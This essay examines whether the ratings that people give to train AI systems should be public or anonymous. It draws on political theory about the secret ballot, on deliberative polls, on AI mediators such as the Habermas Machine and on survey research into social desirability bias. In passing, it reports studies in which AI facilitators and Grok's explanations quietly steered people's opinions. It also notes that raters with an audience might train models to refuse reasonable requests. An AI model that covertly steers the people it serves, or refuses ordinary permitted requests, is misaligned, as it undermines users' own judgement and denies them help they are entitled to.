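People who rate a chatbot's answers help shape how it answers other people, even though rating feels like a consumer choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) compares these training decisions to content moderation on social media, since they determine how a system responds to everyone's questions and which requests it refuses. The study also found that people disagree about how strict a model's guardrails should be and how human-like it should act, and that they mean different things by truthfulness. A rater who prefers strict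 guardrails therefore helps decide what strangers can ask. Someone who adjusts the tone of their own assistant is more like Mill's club member and doesn't have to explain their choice to anyone.

Mill's argument fits AI better than it fits modern elections in one respect. Most adults in his time could not vote, and he thought voters were answerable to them too. He wrote that a man's wife and daughters were entitled to know whether he had supported a candidate who would let married women own property. Most people who use a chatbot have never been among its paid raters, and there may be only a few raters. If OpenAI's 40 or so contractors had shared the InstructGPT work equally, each would have ranked answers to about 825 prompts. A single ranking mattered as little as a single ballot, but each contractor's habits would have shaped about a fortieth of the data, which is closer to the influence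 of a member of a small parliament than to that of a voter.

All this supports asking raters what the model *ought* to do rather than what they like. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly argues that a system trained to win approval from a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice, so preferences are evidence about how it should behave but not the final standard. But a developer could ask anonymous raters which answer would be best for everyone who might receive it, so this argument alone does not show that feedback should be public. Supporters of public feedback claim three separate benefits: better judgements, a more legitimate result, and errors that people can trace and correct.

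### Better judgements

Publicity can improve a rating only if the rater expects questions about it from someone worth answering. Posting tens of thousands of comparisons online under raters' names would rarely create that expectation, because few strangers would read them. Manin makes this point about ballots in *Open Voting in General Elections*. With millions of votes on display, people would look up those of friends, relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Voters would therefore answer to their own social circle rather than to the whole public, as Mill imagined, and Manin sees no reason to think a person's circle any less selfish, incompetent or malicious than the person.

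Brennan and Pettit could reply that they wanted the questions to come from friends and associates. That works for a presidential election, because everybody has heard of it. A rater's friends would have to read a prompt and two long answers before they could ask anything useful, and a colleague or activist with a grievance is more likely than a friend to make that effort.

There is also some evidence against Elster's mechanism. Daniel Naurin, who studied industry lobbyists in the European Union, and Nina Eliasoph, who studied activists, both found people appealing to self-interest more in public than in private, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Raters might behave differently, because lobbyists and activists represent a side and their supporters may want to see them fight for it. Experiments in which people must justify a judgement are closer to the rater's situation.

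A developer can use Mill's best psychological point without publishing anything. If raters have to justify their choices to a reviewer in two sentences, they must think of a defence before choosing.

### Legitimacy and the paid rater

Making feedback public might make the result more legitimate even if it didn't make the result better. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) distinguishes legitimacy from quality, noting that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms through processes that people accepted as democratic. The argument from legitimacy is that people who must live with a decision are entitled to know who made it and why.

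Payment alone doesn't disqualify a contractor who is paid per item from holding a public trust, since judges and members of parliament draw salaries. The bigger difficulty is that the contractor follows the developer's instructions, may lose the work by disagreeing too often, and has no say in how much each rating counts.

The answer also depends on which of Coyne's three jobs the rater is doing. If raters merely extend the designers' judgement, the designers should answer for the result. A rater who supplies evidence is more like a witness, who must be honest but doesn't decide the case. Mill's argument applies properly to raters who exercise authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's contractors hardly fit that description, since OpenAI chose them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Mill also warned that people seldom rise above what society seems to expect of them, and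 paying raters per item suggests that the developer expects speed.

Even representatives of the public may not need to give their names. Mill's own comparison was with jurors, who argue behind closed doors and don't publish their reasons. (English verdicts in his day had to be unanimous, so everyone knew how each juror had voted, but not what each had said.) Much of a verdict's legitimacy comes from how the court selects jurors, the public trial and the possibility of appeal. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies some of this thinking to AI. It replaces ad hoc pools of raters with panels drawn by a transparent lottery under demographic quotas, or with weights derived from such a lottery. The researchers use only de-identified rater numbers. They hope the method will make training more legitimate, but admit that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

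Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, also argue that legitimacy depends on the procedure. They study computer tools that summarise what a group thinks, and argue that designers should state their choices openly so that others can judge whether those choices are legitimate. They would use the resulting summaries to guide public debate but would not make them binding. A developer training on ratings could follow this advice without naming anyone, by publishing how it recruits raters, what it asks them, how it handles disagreement and why it weights the answers as it does.

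The demand for names is more convincing for the people who design the procedure or write the rules. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, complains that small groups inside companies set these rules behind closed doors, and that the public learns about them only when journalists investigate. Siu, who helps run the Stanford laboratory that organises public forums on AI with Meta, wants companies to bring representative groups of users into the process. Rule-writers have far more control than raters, and they can explain a whole policy rather than a single click. Proposals for public constitutional councils are based on this difference.

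### Tracing and correcting errors

Raters' reasons are most obviously useful when some of their choices rest on a mistake. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a medicine, and 55 choose A. The Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead by 0.20 on the reward model's scale. But the raters' notes show that 15 of those who chose A believed its false statement about the dose. If the developer discards those 15 choices, B leads by 45 to 40, or 0.12. If all 15 would have chosen B had they known the truth, B's lead should be 0.41. Without the notes, the developer would see only a modest majority for A and train the model towards a dangerous answer.

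To make this correction, the developer needs only the raters' reasons, not their names. If it also wants to check a rater's other ratings, it needs a stable number for each rater. Publishing the reasons without names would also let outsiders find errors that the developer shares with the raters. The developer would need to edit the reasons carefully, because a nurse who explains a choice by describing an incident at work may be easy to identify.

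Names do help expose conflicts of interest. If one of those raters worked for the medicine's manufacturer, a journalist or a competitor might recognise the name even if the developer had missed the connection. Confidential declarations of interest would reveal some of these conflicts, but outsiders would have to trust the developer to check them. Names matter more for a panel of twenty people writing principles than for thousands of raters, because each panel member has more influence and outsiders could realistically look into all of them.

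### Conformity, performance and exclusion

The obvious objection to public feedback is that people will follow the crowd. Mill replies that dissenters benefit most from having to defend their views, because they must find firm ground for them: "Nothing has so steadying an influence as working against pressure." But he adds that people rarely do what they expect others to blame them for unless they have already made up their minds. By his account, publicity preserves firm dissent but loses tentative dissent. That loss may be tolerable in a parliament, but not in training a reward model, which weights mild and passionate preferences equally.

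Brennan and Pettit reply that varied company protects people from conformity. This argument is stronger for a panel from all walks of life than for annotators who share an employer, a set of instructions and a chat channel. Those annotators look more like the closed communities that they make an exception for. Elster also worries that people may really change their minds because they see which way the majority is going, and a secret vote at the end doesn't remove that worry. He would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it.

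People also perform when they have an audience. Madison defended the closed constitutional convention by arguing that delegates who had committed themselves publicly would have felt obliged to keep their positions, even against a better argument. Elster's theory relies on the same pressure to be consistent, which he expects to hold people to their public-spirited reasons, but it can also hold them to bad ones. The political theorist Simone Chambers, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, grants that an audience pushes speakers towards reasons that appeal to the public interest but warns that it can make those reasons shallow or manipulative. A rater with an audience might choose the more cautious of two answers because "it seemed safer" is easy to say, and many such choices could train a model to refuse reasonable requests.

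Exclusion is the hardest objection to answer. Elster notes that people willing to take part in demanding public discussions come disproportionately from privileged groups and may form a "self-elected elite". Manin adds that open voting gives wealthy people more power over others, since it is easier to influence an action one can see. Even if coercion is rare, it mainly affects people who depend on others for work or housing, which is a reason to keep votes secret for everyone. Coercion can also grow later, when it may be too late to restore secrecy.

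Brennan and Pettit answer that modern democracies have laws against intimidation, and that unions and tenants' associations balance the power of employers and landlords. Where intimidation persists, as it did in Northern Ireland when they wrote, they accept secret voting as a second best. A freelance annotator who depends on one platform, or who lives under a government that punishes dissent, has few of these protections. Publishing a dataset of named ratings would also go well beyond their proposal, because it would create a permanent record, and they relied partly on the absence of records to rule out rewards and punishments after the vote.

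Their ban on opting out would also be hard to copy. James Johnson and Orr, in *Should Secret Voting Be Mandatory?*, argue for the opposite compulsion, requiring everyone to vote and to vote secretly, so that nobody can bribe or frighten voters into choosing a candidate or staying at home. A developer can't compel people to rate the way a state can compel them to vote, so if it insists on names, anyone with a lot to lose can decline.

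Philosophers have also questioned whether ordinary citizens owe this kind of explanation. In *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, Lever (2007) argues that Mill's view fits poorly with the different powers and responsibilities of voters and their representatives, and with legitimate differences of interest and belief among voters. In *Privacy and Democracy*, Lever (2015) defends privacy as part of what makes a government democratic, as well as a protection against bribes and threats. If that is right, a rater could reasonably want privacy even where nobody would retaliate. Raters may have more influence than voters, but unlike members of parliament, they haven't sought public office. A developer that wants them to accept the scrutiny that comes with office would have to offer them some of its protections too.

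## The case for discussing openly and answering privately

A developer could protect raters by letting them discuss a question openly and then answer it privately. Reasons are useful only if other people can hear them and reply, which favours an open discussion. Keeping the final answers private makes it harder to bribe or punish raters, because doing either depends on knowing how they answered.

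Ferejohn also distinguishes secret discussion from secret voting. A committee that meets in secret, like the American constitutional convention, hides its discussion only from outsiders, whereas a secret ballot also hides each member's choice from the other members.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Bentham described how members of the Polish Permanent Council in the late 18th century voted openly and then in secret on the same question. A developer that copied them could measure the pressure on its raters without exposing anyone. If 70% chose the more cautious answer openly and only 55% chose it in secret, the audience would probably explain much of the difference. But an open vote can also affect the secret one that follows. Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, cites research by MacCoun and Kerr in which a show of hands locked people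 into their positions more than a secret vote did. The 15-point gap might therefore be smaller than the audience's real effect.

### Why deliberative polls end with a private questionnaire

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, avoid this problem by asking for opinions only in private. As Fishkin describes the method, pollsters recruit a random sample of the public, and an advisory committee whose members hold differing views prepares a balanced account of the debate. Participants read it, talk in small groups and question competing experts. They then give their opinions in confidential questionnaires, which the organisers compare with the participants' earlier views. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports on the first such poll, which brought 301 people from across Britain to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss rising crime.

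The questionnaires are confidential to avoid distortion from "social pressures for consensus", according to McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking*. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. To estimate those conclusions, the organisers need to know how many people hold each view after the discussion. They don't ask for a group verdict because it would leave out most of this information.

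Requiring a group verdict could also change the discussion. *Deliberative Distortions?* notes that deliberation need not end in agreement, and warns that making a collective decision may alter the discussion's effects. Members of a group that has to agree have a reason to wear down anyone who holds out, but they gain much less by doing so if each person will answer alone.

This format suits preference-based training, because a reward model is trained on individual choices and does not need a group verdict. The answers are confidential but not fully anonymous, because the organisers have to match each person's two questionnaires to see who changed their mind. For that, they need at least a number for every participant.

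### Behind closed doors

Deliberative polls keep participants' answers private. Other institutions also close the discussion to outsiders. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), a well-known argument for closed discussion, Simone Chambers warns that an audience can make reasons shallow. Chambers calls such reasons "plebiscitary" and adds that they may appeal to "the worst that we have in common".

Suppose a panel is deciding whether a chatbot should help novelists write about suicide. If the meeting is livestreamed, a member who says "we must protect vulnerable people" will sound right to almost everyone, and a member who asks what that means for a novelist or a bereaved parent may sound callous. The panel can spend an hour on that question if it meets in private.

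Meeting in private is not enough by itself, because publicity also makes speakers look for the best reasons they can find, which Chambers calls its "Socratic" effect. In a passage that Pitseys quotes, Chambers writes that a closed group can check whether a policy serves the public by imagining how the public would react, but often can't use this method to check whether it has found the best reasons. If so, a closed group needs members who really disagree.

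Pitseys saw the benefits of secrecy while working as a political adviser in Belgium's negotiations of 2010 and 2011, when the country went more than 500 days without a federal government. The parties had to try out unpopular compromises and borderline readings of the constitution, which they could do only because everyone treated each proposal as something to "read and delete". Pitseys still favors publicity, because nobody can prove that closed talks produce better reasoning overall, and the negotiators shouldn't be the ones to judge. The same objection would apply to an AI company that held a closed panel and then announced that the discussion had gone well.

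Juries also deliberate in secret. With narrow exceptions, English law forbids jurors to reveal what anyone said in the jury room, so a juror can voice a doubt and later drop it without explaining the change to the defendant's family or a newspaper. But a jury must deliver a joint verdict, so its members generally know how the others voted, whereas a deliberative poll keeps each person's final answer from the rest of the group.

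### Ways to separate a judgement from a name

A developer has several ways to publish something about raters' judgements while protecting the raters, and can combine them.

| Design | What outsiders see | Who can identify the rater | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons published without names | The reasons | The organiser, if it keeps a record | Personal details or writing style can give someone away |
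| Lasting pseudonym | Everything one rater has said, under one label | The organiser, if it issued the label | One revealing remark exposes the whole record |
| Identity known only to the organiser | Totals, or nothing | The organiser | A leak, a court order or a vindictive employer |
| Disclosure after a delay | Nothing at first, then names | Eventually everyone | Raters know that their names will come out |
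| Proof that a rater is one real person | That each rater is a different, eligible person | Nobody, if the system works | People can lend or sell their credentials |

Delayed disclosure, which some central banks use for meeting transcripts, works best when the danger is temporary, as in a negotiation. It gives less protection to a rater whose opinions may become more dangerous to hold over time.

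Proving that someone is a real person without learning who it is sounds impossible, but cryptographers have known how to do it since the 1980s. One method is the blind signature. An office checks a rater's passport and then signs a serial number without seeing it, much as someone might sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. In a simplified version, the rater's device picks a random serial number m and a random disguise r, and sends the office m multiplied by r<sup>e</sup>, where e is a public number. The office signs by raising this to a secret power d, chosen so that the powers e and d cancel out:

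$$(m\,r^e)^d = m^d\, r \pmod n$$

The device divides by r, which leaves m<sup>d</sup>, a valid signature on a number the office never saw. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives back m. If the office signs one number per person and the developer accepts each number only once, nobody can take part twice. A rater who uses the same number for every task has a lasting pseudonym. If the rater uses a fresh number for each task, the developer can't link their ratings, but it also can't notice if they are clicking at random.

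None of these designs helps if the published results reveal individual answers. When all five members of a group choose the same answer, publishing the group's total reveals how each of them voted. Organisers can avoid this by publishing only totals pooled across many groups.

### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator can keep the discussion private as well as the answer. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The system works like a mediator who meets each party alone and carries proposals between them. Groups typically had five members, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question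 took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member spent five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A reward model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The members ranked the leading statements themselves, and the winner went back to the group.
4. Each member privately wrote a critique of it.
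5. The system drafted revised statements using the critiques. The members ranked these too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

This reward model predicts a separate ranking for each person, unlike the usual one in RLHF, so opposing groups' rankings aren't merged until the system counts the votes. The counting rule also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

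The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, a member of each of 75 groups acted as the mediator. These mediators were trained and received a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison had no critique stage. In other experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They also preferred revisions that used their critiques to revisions that ignored them, so they weren't simply choosing the later statement.

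Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not change. In rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, agreement seemed to rise by a similar amount, so the effect may be due more to private mediation than to AI.

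Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. They had 29% of the weight in the first statement and 36% after the critiques. Even so, people's own opinions drifted towards the majority more often than away from it.

These questions were about British public policy, and they are more like the principles in a constitution than a choice between two chatbot answers. The method would also be slow for ordinary ratings. A 15-minute round with five people for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts would take more than 41,000 person-hours.

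In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue that people may be franker with a mediator that won't judge them, and report that participants in the 2024 study almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They accept that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy. To reach 1,000 people, they suggest starting with 100 groups of ten and merging the groups' statements in stages, because a single statement written to please everyone might have very little content. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that scale is also limited because participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, and it explores delegating this work to AI representatives. For collecting feedback, this would partly defeat the purpose, since the developer would be learning from an AI's guess about what a person thinks.

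Critics object to the goal of consensus as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that designers could instead prompt the system to describe where people disagree. That would be more useful to a developer who needs to know whether its raters are split.

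### Pressure, mismatched reasons and steering

Private answers protect raters from pressure when they vote, but pressure can also keep them quiet in the discussion beforehand. Suppose six of ten raters prefer answer A and four prefer answer B. B's supporters have an argument that would persuade two of the others, but they are afraid to make it. All ten then vote honestly in secret, and A wins six to four. The ballot records their opinions correctly, but B would have won six to four if its supporters had made their argument.

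Private written opinions reduce this problem, because B's supporters can make their argument to the mediator without anyone knowing whose it is. Live discussions are harder to protect, and trying to include quiet members can backfire. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested an AI facilitator that called on people in front of the whole group. This may have encouraged participation, but it made some people uncomfortable, and the study suggests that a facilitator could contact people individually instead.

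Another objection is that people can argue for one thing and vote for another. A panel member might praise tolerance in the discussion and then privately choose the less tolerant rule, so the public record of reasons wouldn't explain the result. Mill would have called this an invitation to betray a trust. Defenders of secret voting can answer that the vote may equally be honest and the speech insincere, and that requiring them to match would again put the vote under pressure from the audience. A developer can reduce the problem by asking each person for a short private reason with the final answer and publishing the reasons without names, because people have less cause to lie in private, though they still can.

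An AI mediator can also steer people without their noticing. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people divided a total of $7,200 in real donations among nine charities, in groups of three and under temporary animal names such as "Lion" and "Goose". In each round, participants individually divided money among three charities, chatted for five minutes, and then individually divided it again. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with one facilitator and 3.8 points lower with another than in groups with no facilitator.

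The transcripts suggest that this happened because the facilitators often repeated unusual proposals when they summarised the chat, which made those proposals look more official. Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator and reported more trust in the process. Many said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, although turn-taking was no more equal. The steering analysis was exploratory, and the rules gave more influence over the donations to groups that agreed, so people had a reason to adopt any number the facilitator repeated. Still, having people give their final answers individually did not keep the facilitator's influence out of the results.

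Tessler and colleagues checked whether the Habermas Machine steered groups and found no significant link between the slant of its statements and the direction groups moved. That is reassuring about one system, but a small change in instructions can change how another behaves. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) audited a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. The feature favoured the pro-life side on posts about abortion, and the researchers traced this to one part of the prompt X had written.

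If one AI mediates every group, its slant affects them all, and adding more groups won't average it out. The risk is greater when the mediator belongs to the company whose model the feedback will train. That company could randomly assign groups to mediators from different developers, leave some groups without a mediator, and compare the private answers at the end.

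## How far people misreport when others can see their answers

For about 70 years, survey researchers have tried to find out how often people change their answers to avoid disapproval, a problem they call social desirability bias. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of the sample said they had voted, while official turnout was 63% (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020, *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*). Faulty memory and non-voters who refuse to answer surveys explain part of such gaps, but some people also lie about having voted.

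The bias has two parts. People manage the impression they make on others, as when a non-voter tells an interviewer that they voted. Kuran's preference falsification is the same behaviour applied to opinions. People also flatter themselves sincerely, so someone who sees themselves as a conscientious citizen may not admit, even to themselves, how often they don't vote. Anonymity reduces impression management by removing the audience, but it doesn't reduce self-flattery, because people always know what they answered.

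*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) treats fear of material loss, such as a fine or a lost job, as a separate motive for misreporting. Anonymity should reduce that fear too, but only if people believe they are anonymous, and they have some reason to doubt it. Researchers showed in 2013 that the supposedly anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, could reveal who the workers were. Another study found that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together are enough to identify 87% of the US population. A developer that wants a balanced pool of raters collects similar details.

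### Measuring what people won't say

Researchers usually can't look up what someone really thinks, but they can compare a direct question with one that hides each person's answer. Political scientists mostly do this with a list experiment. Suppose they split a sample at random. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a pet", and reports only how many are true, averaging 2.1. The other group sees the same four plus "I enjoy jokes about foreigners", and averages 2.5. Because the groups are random, the extra 0.4 must come from the added statement, so about 40% of people enjoy the jokes. If only 30% admit it when asked directly, the bias is 10 points, and a quarter of the people who enjoy the jokes have denied it.

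In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody can tell whether a count of three includes the statement about jokes. Someone who reports all five reveals their answer, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person. Respondents still know what they are counting, so the method can detect impression management and fear, but not self-flattery.

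The method is also very imprecise. Only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and differences in who owns a pet or drinks coffee blur the result further. With N people split evenly, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi) + 4V + 4C}{N-1}$$

where π is the true share who hold the sensitive view, V is the variance of the harmless count, and C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive view. Blair and colleagues use typical values from past studies, V = 0.75 and C = 0.025, and set π at one half. The top line is then 0.25 + 3.0 + 0.1 = 3.35, nearly all of it from the harmless statements. For a direct question with a 10-point bias, the equivalent figure is 0.24, about a fourteenth as much. A list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. If 2,000 people had produced the 40% and 30% in the example, the bias could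 plausibly be anything from about 2 to 18 points.

A survey of 1,927 Kenyans after their 2007 election shows the imprecision in practice. One version of the list added "You received money from a party or politician", and another added voting for someone because of such money. The counts that Blair and colleagues reprint imply that 20% had received money and 23% had voted because of it. The true second figure can't be higher than the first, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points. People were about as willing to report receiving money when asked directly as they were on the list, but far fewer would say directly that they had voted because of it, which suggests they were embarrassed about being influenced by the money rather than about receiving it.

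### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment up to the end of 2017 and found 487, in 154 papers. They analysed the 264, from 92 papers, that included a direct question for comparison and a prediction about which way people would misreport. The table gives the average gap between direct answers and list estimates for each topic, in percentage points. A minus sign means people admitted to less when asked directly than the list implied, and a plus sign means they claimed more.

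| Subject | Expected misreporting | Studies | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Hiding it | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Turning out to vote | Exaggerating it | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | Hiding it | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | Hiding it | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Hiding it | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Hiding it | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
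| Support for an authoritarian regime | Exaggerating it | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| All subjects | Hiding | 196 | −4 | −5 to −2 |
| All subjects | Exaggerating | 68 | +12 | +8 to +15 |

(The article's running text misstates ten numbers, including the sign of the −1 for sexual orientation. *Errata* confirms the figures in the table.)

The researchers had expected people to hide prejudice, but the average gaps are close to zero, and the gap for racial prejudice is in the opposite direction from the one they expected. Either people were honest about the particular attitudes in these surveys, or the list did not make them feel safe enough to admit to them. Results also vary widely around the averages. For support of authoritarian regimes, the researchers expect half of all questions to have a bias between 5 and 24 points, and one study found a bias of 43 points.

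To explain the variation, Blair and colleagues propose that people misreport only when four conditions all hold:

1. They have an audience in mind, which can be themselves.
2. They think this audience can work out their answer, at least roughly.
3. They think they know which answer the audience prefers.
4. They expect giving a different answer to cost them or someone else something, from embarrassment to prison.

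All four conditions plausibly hold when a stranger in a police state asks someone about the president. In a free country, the fourth may not hold when someone answers a question about racial attitudes from an interviewer they will never meet again.

These numbers offer only limited reassurance about public feedback, because people mostly gave their direct answers to an interviewer or a survey company, often with a promise of confidentiality, and not to their neighbours. The small gaps suggest that people are fairly honest in ordinary surveys. That supports trusting private ratings, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer published them with names. The averages are also too imprecise to rule out modest biases, though Blair and colleagues say they can rule out averages as large as 10 or 15 points in most cases. Of the 264 experiments, 98 were so small that asking people directly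 would probably have come closer to the truth.

The results of some individual studies also differ from the averages. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, ran list experiments online, where people answered anonymously on their own computers with no interviewer. The measured share who disapproved of an openly gay manager was 67% higher with the list than with direct questions, and the share who identified as something other than heterosexual was 65% higher. These are relative increases, so if 12% had admitted disapproval when asked directly, the list figure would be 20%, a gap of 8 points. The sample was large but not representative. For less personal questions, such as whether a business may legally refuse gay customers, the effects were smaller and not statistically significant.

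### Checking answers against records

A more direct method is to match each person's answer to a record of what they did. Bursztyn and colleagues gathered studies that do this, and most of the errors go in the same direction. In a study of Ugandan firms, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it, while few honest firms falsely admitted to it. Random mistakes wouldn't be so one-sided. Self-reports of tax evasion, benefit fraud and cheating in experiments can understate the true figure by more than half.

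Other subjects produce much smaller errors. People report their education fairly accurately, and over five decades of Norwegian election surveys, 96% of answers about voting matched the official register. A Norwegian experiment in 2019 randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web form. By telephone, 4.2% falsely said they had voted, compared with 2.8% online. In both groups, 0.3% falsely said they hadn't. Removing the interviewer cut false claims of voting by a third. The rest may come from self-flattery, poor memory or distrust of the web form.

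All of this evidence concerns behaviour that leaves a record, and there is no record of what people truly think about a joke. A rater who picks one chatbot answer over another also isn't admitting to wrongdoing. The 85% figure comes from a situation where the truth could cost people money, so it would be a mistake to expect similar misreporting in most ratings.

### Remedies that backfire

Researchers have used the same records to test techniques meant to make people answer honestly, with poor results. In Uganda, the list method raised the false positive rate from 5% to about 18%. In a British study of turnout, it was less accurate than a direct question, apparently because people gave a plausible number without counting.

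Carelessness of this kind can look like dishonesty. Someone who picks a number at random will average 2 on a four-item list and 2.5 on a five-item list, so the method counts half of careless respondents as holding the sensitive view. If the true share is 5% and a fifth of respondents are careless, the estimate comes out at 14%. When the behaviour is rare, those extra 9 points look like people who hid it when asked directly. When it is common, as with voting, carelessness pulls the estimate down and makes honest direct answers look exaggerated. Some of the gaps that Blair and colleagues report may therefore be too large. Coffman and colleagues checked for this by running the same test with eight harmless statements in place of the sensitive one, and seven showed no significant effect.

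In the randomised response technique, each person tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails. If 20 people out of 100 say "no", they must come from the 50 or so who threw heads, so about 30 of those 50, or 60%, have done the thing in question. A "yes" doesn't prove that any particular person has done it. But in one set of experiments, fewer than 23% of participants trusted the technique to keep them anonymous, although more than 79% said they had completely understood the instructions. An elaborate procedure can also alert people that the question is sensitive. Some versions have produced impossible negative estimates because people who should have said "yes" refused to.

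Even a simple promise of anonymity can raise suspicion if researchers stress it too much, so Bursztyn and colleagues advise against drawing attention to it. Lelkes and colleagues warned that students filling in questionnaires for course credit may also take such a promise as permission to make less effort. A developer does better to make its ratings hard to trace and say so once, in plain words.

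### Making people feel watched

List experiments and records show how honest people are in surveys, but to measure an audience's effect on their answers, researchers have to vary the audience. Bischof, Allinger and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Test of the Most Promising Method to Capture Social Desirability*, tried this at the start of online surveys with 5,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Denmark. Some of their treatments failed to convince people that anyone was observing their answers. Others succeeded, but people still answered the same way, even on questions where the researchers expected social desirability bias.

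The researchers' interpretation of this finding has changed. In 2024 they concluded that the method was too risky to use, because it had missed a bias they were sure existed. A revision, *Can Social Desirability Be Manipulated in Online Surveys?*, still called the method unreliable. The latest version, *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys*, concludes that the bias is less of a worry than people thought. The four conditions suggest another possibility, that respondents who believed somebody was watching may have expected no consequences because the observer was a stranger with no power over them. If so, the finding applies well to raters whose answers only a distant data company sees, but poorly to raters whose colleagues can read them.

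*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) tested the effect of a more threatening audience. Students at the University of California rated their agreement with statements about subjects such as removing Confederate statues and using people's preferred pronouns. The experiment promised half of them complete anonymity and hinted to the others that fellow students in the study might see their answers with their names attached. In the working paper, Braghieri (2021) reports that the public group's answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus.

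A shift of 0.24 standard deviations can change many choices between two options. If opinions follow a bell curve and people would split 50–50 in private, the shift makes the split about 59–41. That change of about 9 points is almost as large as the 10-point bias in the list example.

Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, so the gap between the two groups was one and a half times as wide in private as in public. A developer that collected public ratings on such a campus would underestimate how much its raters disagreed. It also couldn't easily correct the answers afterwards, because public answers contained less information. Braghieri found that they revealed 25% to 50% less than private answers about students' backgrounds and about choices the students had made with money at stake. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, gives the loss in the published study as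 30% to 50%. Other students predicted the average shift quite well but mostly failed to see that it depended on political ideology.

The result comes from young people on liberal campuses who had to keep living among their audience. A panel of strangers drawn from a whole country would have less reason to conform, and its members would disagree about which answer was acceptable. But the experiment only hinted that fellow students might see the answers, and a permanent public record of ratings could frighten people more.

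### Hiding the use of AI

Social norms about AI now influence what people admit. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* describes a survey of undergraduates by Ling, Kale and Imas for a 2026 conference paper. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The Hechinger Report adds that the survey was anonymous and had 338 participants, and that a follow-up survey of 98 undergraduates pointed to shame about seeming lazy or unable to do the work.

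Some of the 30-point gap may reflect students overestimating how much their peers use AI, as they have long done with drinking, so it doesn't measure lying alone. The direction of the bias also depends on the setting. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that people might exaggerate their AI use in workplaces where employers want to see it. Other employees have a reason to hide their AI use, since researchers on the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* report that others see workers who use AI as less competent and less diligent.

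Experiments on actual work don't require interpreting what people say about their peers. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a contract extension if an evaluator gave them good feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, the workers followed its advice less often and did the job worse. In an earlier online experiment, Almog (2025) found a similar effect even when other people's impressions had no financial consequences.

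Many raters do work similar to sorting images, so this is some of the most relevant evidence available. It shows that an audience can change how people work as well as what they report, and can make their work less accurate. Raters who use a chatbot to judge a chatbot's answers have the same motive to hide it, which matters to a developer paying for human opinions.

### Which ratings are likely to be sensitive

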